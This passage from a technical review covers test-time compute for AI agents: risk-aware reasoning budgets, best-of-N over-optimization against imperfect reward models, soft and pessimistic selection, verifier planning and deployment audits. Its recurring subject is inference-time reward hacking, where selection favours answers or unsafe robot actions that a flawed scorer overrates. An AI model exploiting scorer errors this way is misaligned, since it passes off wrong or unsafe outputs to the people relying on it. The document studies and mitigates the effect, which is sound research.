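Other methods set an agent's reasoning effort by predicted difficulty. In *Ares*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to choose low, medium or high effort for each step. For training data, they took successful runs and found the lowest effort at which the agent reproduced the right action in at least two of three attempts. On TAU-Bench, a test of agents that use tools, the method used 52.7% fewer reasoning tokens than high effort at every step, with slightly better results.

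Ares's training doesn't account for stakes. The outcome reward is 5 points for a completed task and 0 for a failed one, so an agent that stops before doing any damage gets the same 0 as one that fails after deleting a customer's records. A step also gets a low-effort label if low effort usually produces the right action, even if the occasional mistake would be disastrous. Yang and colleagues discard steps where no effort level works reliably, so the labelled data leave out some of the hardest decisions.

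*AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, proposes tying effort to risk. It calls for "budgeted autonomy", in which an agent plans further ahead and checks more thoroughly when the risk or uncertainty is greater, and tells the user how uncertain it is. This is a direction for research rather than a tested method. CATTS, TrACE and Ares provide working methods, but they set effort by disagreement or difficulty. None of the four works reports a test of a budget tied to irreversible actions.

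Such a budget would need to treat deferring as a separate option. An agent can see the result of a reversible action and correct a mistake, but anything it learns after an irreversible action comes too late. If it waits or asks first, it can still choose whether to act.

Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a database change is right, and a right change is worth 1 point. Asking a person, who always knows the answer, subtracts 0.3 points.

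| Situation | Act now | Ask first | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, a mistake loses 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Irreversible, a mistake loses 20 | −1.1 | 0.6 | 0 |

The agent is equally confident in both cases, but it should act in one and ask in the other. If the reviewer is perfect, asking is better than acting whenever the chance of a mistake times the loss it would cause exceeds the loss from asking. More samples would help only if they gave the agent good evidence about the change, and five samples that share the same misunderstanding don't provide that.

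Human reviewers make mistakes, so the agent should treat human review as another check with its own false accept rate. That rate may be higher for a candidate chosen by a long search, since the search favours answers that look right. Delay can also do irreversible harm, for instance while an attacker is still inside a system. In such cases the agent may have to act on weaker evidence.

Some agents have to execute a candidate to judge it, for example by running a script and looking at the output. Choosing the best candidate afterwards does not undo any side effects. If each script independently has probability ε of doing irreversible damage, the probability that at least one of N scripts does so is 1 − (1 − ε)^N, even with a perfect scorer. Running the scripts in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, avoids this as long as the isolation holds.

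Long tasks also weaken the factor-of-N bound. If an agent picks the best of 5 candidates at each of 17 steps, and each candidate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, the chance of a harmful step is at most 0.85%. But some harm comes only from a particular sequence of steps that each look harmless. Selection can make a given sequence up to 5^17 (about 760 billion) times as likely, so the bound doesn't limit this risk in practice. MIRI's summary reports that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. A cap on the samples at each step isn't enough to prevent this kind of harm, so the agent's whole plan needs a check before the first irreversible step.

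## How can selection against an imperfect scorer be limited?

A developer with an imperfect scorer can draw fewer samples, choose among them less greedily, lower the scores of doubtful answers, or add checks. Each remedy has a setting, such as the number of samples or the size of a penalty, and the best setting may differ between easy and hard queries. Most of the methods below use the same setting for every query.

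### Why true quality rises and then falls

The standard experiment on over-optimization comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Human judgements of thousands of answers would have cost too much, so they let one large reward model stand in for the truth and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then selected answers with a small model and measured quality with the large one. For best-of-N, average true quality closely followed the curve

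d × (α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants that differ between reward models. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls.

The curve describes the decline without explaining it. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, trace it to the answers with the highest scores. Rank all the answers a model might give by score, and let Q(u) be the average true quality at percentile u, where u runs from 0 to 1. Best-of-N then has an average true quality of

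V(N) = ∫ from 0 to 1 of Q(u) × N u^(N−1) du

As the number of samples N grows, the result depends increasingly on the top of the score scale. With 64 samples, the returned answer comes from the top 1% of scores 47% of the time. Khalaf and colleagues derive four patterns from the slope of Q at both ends of the scale.

| As scores rise at the bottom of the scale, quality | As scores rise at the top, quality | Effect of more samples |
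|---|---|---|
| rises | rises | steady improvement |
| rises | falls | improvement, then decline |
| falls | rises | decline, then improvement |
| falls | falls | steady decline |

Suppose Q(u) = u − u^10, so quality rises until about the 77th percentile and then falls to zero at the top. V(N) is then N/(N+1) − N/(N+10), which is 0.41 with one sample, 0.52 with three and 0.12 with 64.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that V(N) never has more turns than Q, so a single peak in Q guarantees at most one peak in V(N). Khalaf and colleagues' main theorem makes the stronger claim that V(N) turns at most once for any Q, as long as true quality is bounded, but this does not hold in general. Adding u^100 to the example makes the very highest scores belong to good answers. V(N) then rises to 0.55 at four samples, falls to 0.45 at 26 and climbs back to 0.58 at 100. It turns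 twice, even though quality rises at both ends of the scale and the table predicts steady improvement. A developer who doesn't know the shape of Q should therefore look at the whole curve instead of stopping at the first decline.

Gui and colleagues also work out which scoring errors make answer quality decline as samples are added. They treat a score as true quality plus an independent random error. If the errors are normally distributed, more samples keep helping. If very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, an extreme score is more likely to come from a huge error than from an excellent answer, and quality eventually falls back to that of a random sample. Quality can fall even lower if the errors are largest on bad answers. In one simulation where best-of-N failed in this way, the scorer still ranked 83% of answer pairs correctly.

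### Finding the peak with labelled answers

HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' method for choosing N, works in four steps:

1. Collect answers that have both a score and a trusted measure of quality, such as the verdict of a much stronger model.
2. Convert the scores to percentiles.
3. Use the labelled answers to estimate the slope of V(N), which is zero when ∫ Q(u) × (1 + N ln u) × u^(N−1) du = 0.
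4. Solve that equation for N numerically and round to a whole number.

For the first example above, the solution is √10 (about 3.2), so the method would draw three samples. For the second example, the equation has two solutions, and a simple solver could return the one at 26, which is a low point.

Khalaf and colleagues repeated the Gao experiment with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and small reward models, some of which they trained on preferences with 25% label noise. They used 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. When quality rose and then fell, they could find the N at which it peaked, but when a reward model's scores didn't match the truth from the start, the best choice was not to select at all. They chose one N for all prompts and didn't break the results down by difficulty.

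A simpler diagnostic is Gui and colleagues' *tail excess*, the average true quality of the top-scoring answers minus the average for all answers. If it is negative, an answer chosen at random is better on average than one chosen from the top scorers.

They computed it for 13 reward models on five public tasks, using 32 answers per prompt. It was negative in six of the 65 model-task combinations, all of them on MBPP+, a set of programming tasks. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two samples and had fallen by 5.9 points at 32. With three others, including the very large Nemotron-340B, any selection lowered accuracy, by 7.6 to 17.1 points at 32 samples.

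Gui and colleagues used this to cap N. On half of the data, they checked whether the top four of the 32 answers had a negative tail excess and, if so, chose the best N. On the other half, the cap gained an average of 9.2 points in the six bad combinations, about the same as a form of soft selection. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a cap would help almost as well as the tail measure did, so the tail measure's main advantage is that it also indicates which budgets are at risk.

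The format of the scorer's input can also change the best N. With 256 answers per problem on MATH-500 and GSM8K, none of four reward models had a statistically supported decline as N increased when given both the question and the answer. When the Tulu reward model was given only the MATH-500 answers, its best N fell from 64 to 4. The decline largely disappeared when a placeholder replaced the question and the rest of the format stayed the same, so the missing question alone doesn't explain it.

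These caps apply to a whole task and reward model, not to single queries, and the main results aren't broken down by difficulty within a task. The average can therefore hide a group of queries where selection does harm. If the tail excess is +0.08 on the easiest 80% of queries and −0.10 on the hardest 20%, the overall figure is +0.044, but an adaptive rule would give its largest budgets to the hardest 20%.

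### Softer selection

Best-of-N always takes the highest score, so one badly overrated answer is enough to spoil the result. Soft best-of-N instead picks each candidate with a probability proportional to

e^(λ × score)

At λ = 0 the choice is random, and at very large λ it is the same as best-of-N. Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 answers to a single prompt, after altering the scores so that only the top 5% were in the wrong order. With the best λ, true reward was about 10% higher than with best-of-N once there were about 50 samples.

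Soft selection has two settings, λ and N, so Khalaf and colleagues also propose a method with only one. *Best-of-Poisson* draws one sample plus a random number of extra ones, taken from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and returns the highest-scoring sample. For a given KL divergence, the highest average score comes from weighting every possible answer by e^(λ × score), but no system can add up those weights over all possible answers. Best-of-Poisson approximates this weighting without the sum, because the chance that all the extra samples fall below percentile u is e^(−μ(1−u)), which has nearly the right exponential shape. When scores are evenly spread, the method needs at most 0.007 nats more KL divergence than the ideal distribution to reach the same average score.

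Best-of-Poisson still over-optimizes when bad answers get the highest scores, so its parameter μ needs tuning, just as N does in best-of-N. The number of samples varies between queries only by chance.

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested selection in robot control, where the chosen action has physical consequences. They had a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements, propose up to 75 short action sequences at a time in a simulated environment. A verifier simulated each sequence, scored it for progress and safety, and chose the highest-scoring one. The researchers then introduced three kinds of error into the verifier's simulation: noise of about 10 cm in the predicted positions of objects, an arm that responded too weakly, and one that responded too strongly.

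Across 60 task cases and all three errors, going from one candidate to 75 raised the share of episodes completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%. With an accurate verifier, the share rose to 49.8%. Selection helped on average, but it made results much worse on some tasks. On a set of tasks near people, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. Khattar and colleagues chose such cases because they showed the effect, and the cases include tasks from both the easiest and the hardest of the three difficulty levels.

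Limiting the choice to actions that the verifier predicted to be safe didn't solve the problem. The number of unsafe decisions rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75, because more candidates meant more chances of selecting an unsafe action that the verifier had wrongly predicted to be safe.

Soft selection with 75 candidates brought modest gains:

| Error in the verifier | Best-of-75: safe completion | Violations | Best soft setting: safe completion | Violations |
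|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm too weak | 48.7% | 7.8% | 53.0% | 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | 47.8% | 9.5% | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| Noisy positions | 44.5% | 9.8% | 45.8% | 8.2% |

Each figure comes from 600 episodes. If the episodes are independent, the 95% interval for the largest gain in completion runs from about −1 to +10 points. For each kind of error, the table gives the best of four soft settings, measured on the same tasks used to compare the settings, but a developer wouldn't know in advance which error the verifier had. The setting doesn't vary by query, and the soft-selection results combine all three difficulty levels.

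### Pessimistic selection

A pessimistic rule assumes that a high score may be wrong. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the whole distribution of returned answers by limiting its chi-squared divergence from the model's own distribution. Chi-squared divergence grows faster than KL divergence when selection makes some answers much more likely.

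To see why this helps, let w be the number of times more likely that selection makes a given answer. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) gives

average overrating of the returned answer ≤ √(average of w²) × typical scoring error

where the average of w² and the typical (root-mean-square) error both refer to ordinary, unselected samples. The chi-squared divergence is the average of w² minus one. For best-of-N, the average of w² is N²/(2N − 1), so the multiplier is 2.9 with 16 samples and 5.7 with 64, and it keeps growing.

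Maximizing the average score minus β/2 times the chi-squared divergence gives the weights

w = max(score − c, 0) ÷ β

The rule sets the cutoff c for each query so that the probabilities add up to one. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.02, the cutoff is 0.8. The system never returns an answer below the 80th percentile, and above it the weight rises steadily to 10. The multiplier in the inequality is 2.6, however many samples the system draws.

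Yu, Wu and Block (2026) note in *From Curiosity to Caution* that a simple accept-or-reject procedure can carry this out. In the example, the system would accept each sample with probability w/10, so accepting one takes ten samples on average. A larger cap makes it more likely that the system accepts something, but hardly changes what it tends to accept. Huang and colleagues can therefore guarantee that quality doesn't fall as N grows. But Yu and colleagues say the rule is too cautious in practice and rarely beats best-of-N with a well-chosen N. The cutoff adapts to each query's scores, but β is the same for every query.

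Yu and colleagues penalize individual answers instead. They train a small second network to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer, using ordinary answers from the language model without correctness labels. The second network predicts well for familiar kinds of answer and badly for unusual ones, so the system subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from each answer's score.

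They trained the second network only on GSM8K questions, then tested it on GSM8K and two harder datasets. The answers came from Llama-3.2-3B. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any number of samples, then the accuracy with 512 samples.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
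| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, where it gained 9.6 points at 512 samples. On the two harder datasets, ignoring the reward model altogether worked best, which fits the earlier evidence that scorers can be unreliable on hard and unfamiliar queries.

The MATH-500 accuracy is suspiciously low, though. In Bay and Yearick's analysis, a vote by a smaller model from the same family reached 45% on 500 MATH problems. The marking may have rejected many correct answers because of their format. Yu and colleagues' examples show that the penalty favours answers in the usual format, so part of its gain may come from better formatting.

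The second network's prediction target and size also affect selection. When it predicted the output of a random network instead of the reward model's representation, accuracy at 512 samples never exceeded 74.9%. A larger network that predicted the representation more accurately did slightly worse at selection, probably because it also learned to predict the representation of unusual answers.

Each answer gets its own penalty, but the overall strength of the penalty is the same for every query. Yu and colleagues compared datasets of different difficulty but didn't compare difficulty levels within a dataset. The method is also better suited to unusual answers than to unusual queries. If the query is unfamiliar, every candidate may get a large penalty, which leaves their order much the same. A system could abstain when all the penalties are large, but that would be a different use of the method.

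### Planning from a labelled pilot

All the methods so far keep the model and the scorer fixed. Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, uses a labelled pilot to jointly choose which models to sample from, how many samples to draw, and how many times to call the verifier or how strict to make it.

The pilot typically has 8 to 64 samples for each task in a calibration set, with a correctness label and the verifier's verdict for every sample. From these SPLIT estimates:

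- how widely solve rates vary between tasks, including how many tasks are nearly hopeless;
- how far two models fail on the same tasks;
- how often the verifier accepts right and wrong answers, and whether those rates change from task to task;
- how often repeated verifier calls make the same mistake on the same answer.

SPLIT then lists the configurations that fit the budget, predicts each one's success rate with the earlier success formula, and picks the one with the highest predicted rate. Iyengar tested the choice on tasks outside the pilot and measured its *regret*, which is how many percentage points it fell short of the best configuration in hindsight.

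| Setting | SPLIT | Some fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, simulated verifier | 0.54 | always use the strongest model: 12.35 |
| CodeContests, public tests | 0.62 | always use the most accurate model per unit of cost: 3.74 |
| MATH-500, language-model judges | 0.06 | one judge call: 0.10; nine calls: 1.69 |
| GPQA, language-model judges | 0.02 | one judge call: 2.58; nine calls: 3.84 |
| SWE-bench Verified, verifier threshold | 0.33 | fixed threshold of 0.5: 2.62 |

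Across all settings, SPLIT's regret was between 0.02 and 0.8 points, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. The strongest model did badly on MATH because the smallest budgets were too small for even one of its samples. On SWE-bench, using the verifier with only one attempt lowered the share of solved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct fixes and there was no second attempt. SPLIT used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more.

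Regret can stay small even when the predictions are poor. If SPLIT overestimates every configuration by ten points, it still puts them in the right order.

The reported range depends on using a suitable model of the verifier. On SWE-bench, the verifier was more lenient on easy issues, and a version of SPLIT that assumed the same error rates on every issue had a regret of 2.36 points. SPLIT can instead choose between two verifier models automatically, which gave a regret of 0.56. On GPQA, where the judges' accept rates also changed with difficulty, using average rates roughly doubled the predicted gain from extra judge calls.

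Simple rules sometimes beat SPLIT, mostly by small margins. When prices made one model the obvious choice, always using that model beat SPLIT by about half a point. SPLIT's forecasts of best-of-N success on SWE-bench were off by 3.3 points on average, compared with 1.6 points for a simple fitted curve. A pilot on outdated models forecast newer models' coverage poorly.

SPLIT's basic plan uses one configuration for all tasks, so it doesn't adjust the budget to each query's difficulty. Iyengar's online version adapts to each query by updating its estimates after every rejection. Neither version withholds doubtful answers, because both count an abstention as a failure. The same fitted quantities could also predict wrong answers, and a planner could then subtract a loss for each one.

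### Checking hard problems more often

A search that builds solutions step by step can also vary the number of steps between verifier calls, as Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) did in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*. Checking after every step gives ordinary beam search, and checking only complete solutions gives best-of-N.

On MATH, harder problems needed more frequent checks to keep at least 95% of the accuracy of checking every step. At smaller budgets, problems at levels 4 and 5 often needed a check every one or two steps. Larger budgets allowed longer gaps between checks, especially on easier problems.

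Chen and colleagues then chose the gap for each difficulty level on 250 validation problems and tested these choices on MATH-500. With 64 generations per problem, the method reached 90.1% accuracy, compared with 87.0% for beam search and 87.6% for best-of-N, and used about half as much compute. It beat a more varied form of beam search by only 0.9 points.

This setting does vary with difficulty, and the experiments measured its effect at each level. But the benchmark supplied the difficulty levels, and a deployed system would have to predict them. The pattern also didn't hold on AIME, where checking less often tended to work better at medium and large budgets. Chen and colleagues suggest that those problems may need broader exploration, or that the verifier may be less reliable on them.

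Frequent checks of partial solutions also give the verifier more chances to discard a path that would have led to the right answer. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* found that this was the main cause of failure. The MATH result therefore supports closer guidance during a search, with a verifier that works on those problems, but it isn't evidence that rechecking a finished answer makes it more reliable.

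### A procedure for deployment

A deployer can combine these methods into a procedure. Experiments directly support some of its steps, while others are inferences from the formulas and related experiments.

**Measuring accept rates by difficulty group.** The deployer can label samples from real queries, group the queries by solve rate, and measure how often the verifier accepts right and wrong answers in each group. The invented example below has three groups with equal numbers of samples. The last column adds a second check that passes 90% of right answers and a third of the wrong ones that passed the first.

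| Group | Solve rate | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Precision | With second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 95% | 4% | 97% | 99% |
| Medium | 20% | 85% | 6% | 78% | 91% |
| Hard | 2% | 60% | 8% | 13% | 29% |

Suppose a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, so accepted answers must be at least 80% reliable. The easy group needs one check, the medium group needs two, and the system should abstain on the hard group. Precision over all the samples is 84%, so a deployer who measured only the average would use one check everywhere.

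Iyengar's SWE-bench result supports letting verifier error rates vary by task. Setting a separate policy for each group is an inference from that result. Small groups also give rough estimates. For example, 2,000 samples from the hard group would contain only about 40 right answers, so the 60% figure would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

The deployer should repeat the measurement whenever the answering model changes. Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an old and weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. For reward models, adjusting the threshold can correct for this kind of difference. With 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama passed a fixed threshold more often than wrong answers from the 8-billion version. After Iyengar reset the thresholds so that 90% of each Llama model's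 right answers passed, this happened with only nine reward models.

**The deployer can cap samples and nats for each query.** For best-of-N, the deployer can plot true quality against N for each difficulty group and set the cap where quality peaks. A limit in nats lets the deployer compare best-of-N with a verifier that accepts or rejects samples. A limit of two nats allows best-of-N up to 19 samples, and it restricts the verifier to tests that at least 13.5% of the model's samples would pass. After 21 rejections in a row, the pass rate is probably lower than that, so the system should stop. The hard group above has a pass rate of 9%, so it would exceed the limit.

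Gui and colleagues tested caps for whole tasks on held-out data, and Stroebl and colleagues measured the best number of attempts under different losses. Caps for each difficulty group and limits in nats for each query are inferences. The two-nat limit is only an example, and the right value depends on where quality peaks for the scorer in use.

**Allowing the system to abstain.** If a query reaches its cap without an acceptable answer, the system should return nothing or pass the query to a person. Liu and colleagues tested refusal for close votes with BARS. The precision formula suggests also using refusal in long verifier-guided searches, with a threshold that depends on the stakes, but this is an inference.

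**Deployers can audit late acceptances with a separate check.** The system should record how many candidates it rejected before accepting one. The deployer can then compare answers accepted on, say, the first two attempts, attempts 3 to 10, and later attempts. If 6% of queries needed more than ten attempts, a random sample of 200 answers would include only about 12 of them, so the deployer should draw equal numbers from each band. The deployer should include the early band because an overly lenient verifier accepts wrong answers there.

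The auditor should make different mistakes from the original verifier. On MATH-500, Iyengar found that at least six of eight language-model judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Using the majority vote of nine judge calls instead of a single call raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, the same change reduced wrong acceptances by a quarter, so the deployer has to test whether another check reduces errors. Stroebl and colleagues and Rao and colleagues found more errors among late acceptances, but the proposal to audit is only inferred from those results.

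**Testing at the cap as well as at the average budget** can reveal errors that rarely appear at the average. An adaptive system may average 16 samples per query but allow 256 on the hardest. In the earlier example, where one sample in a thousand is a wrong answer with the top score, a search using all 256 samples would draw such an answer about 23% of the time, compared with 1.6% at 16 samples. Gui and colleagues note more generally that testing up to a given number of samples can't establish what happens beyond it.

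The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a related problem with measuring what AI agents can do in *More compute, more capability*. The compute an agent needs grows with the time a task takes a skilled person, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's cybersecurity suite were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. On a health benchmark, where agents have few ways to check their own work, performance levelled off within the usual budget.

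Testing at the cap for scorer failures is an inference from AISI's results, because AISI measured success rather than wrong answers that a scorer accepted. The reasoning still applies because tests at low budgets leave out the long searches that an adaptive system runs on hard queries. AISI now evaluates models at several budgets and is working to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the hardest tasks a model can solve are still getting harder as compute grows. A deployer can similarly plot results against compute for each difficulty group, with separate lines for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. If only the wrong answers are still increasing near the cap, the cap for that group is too high.
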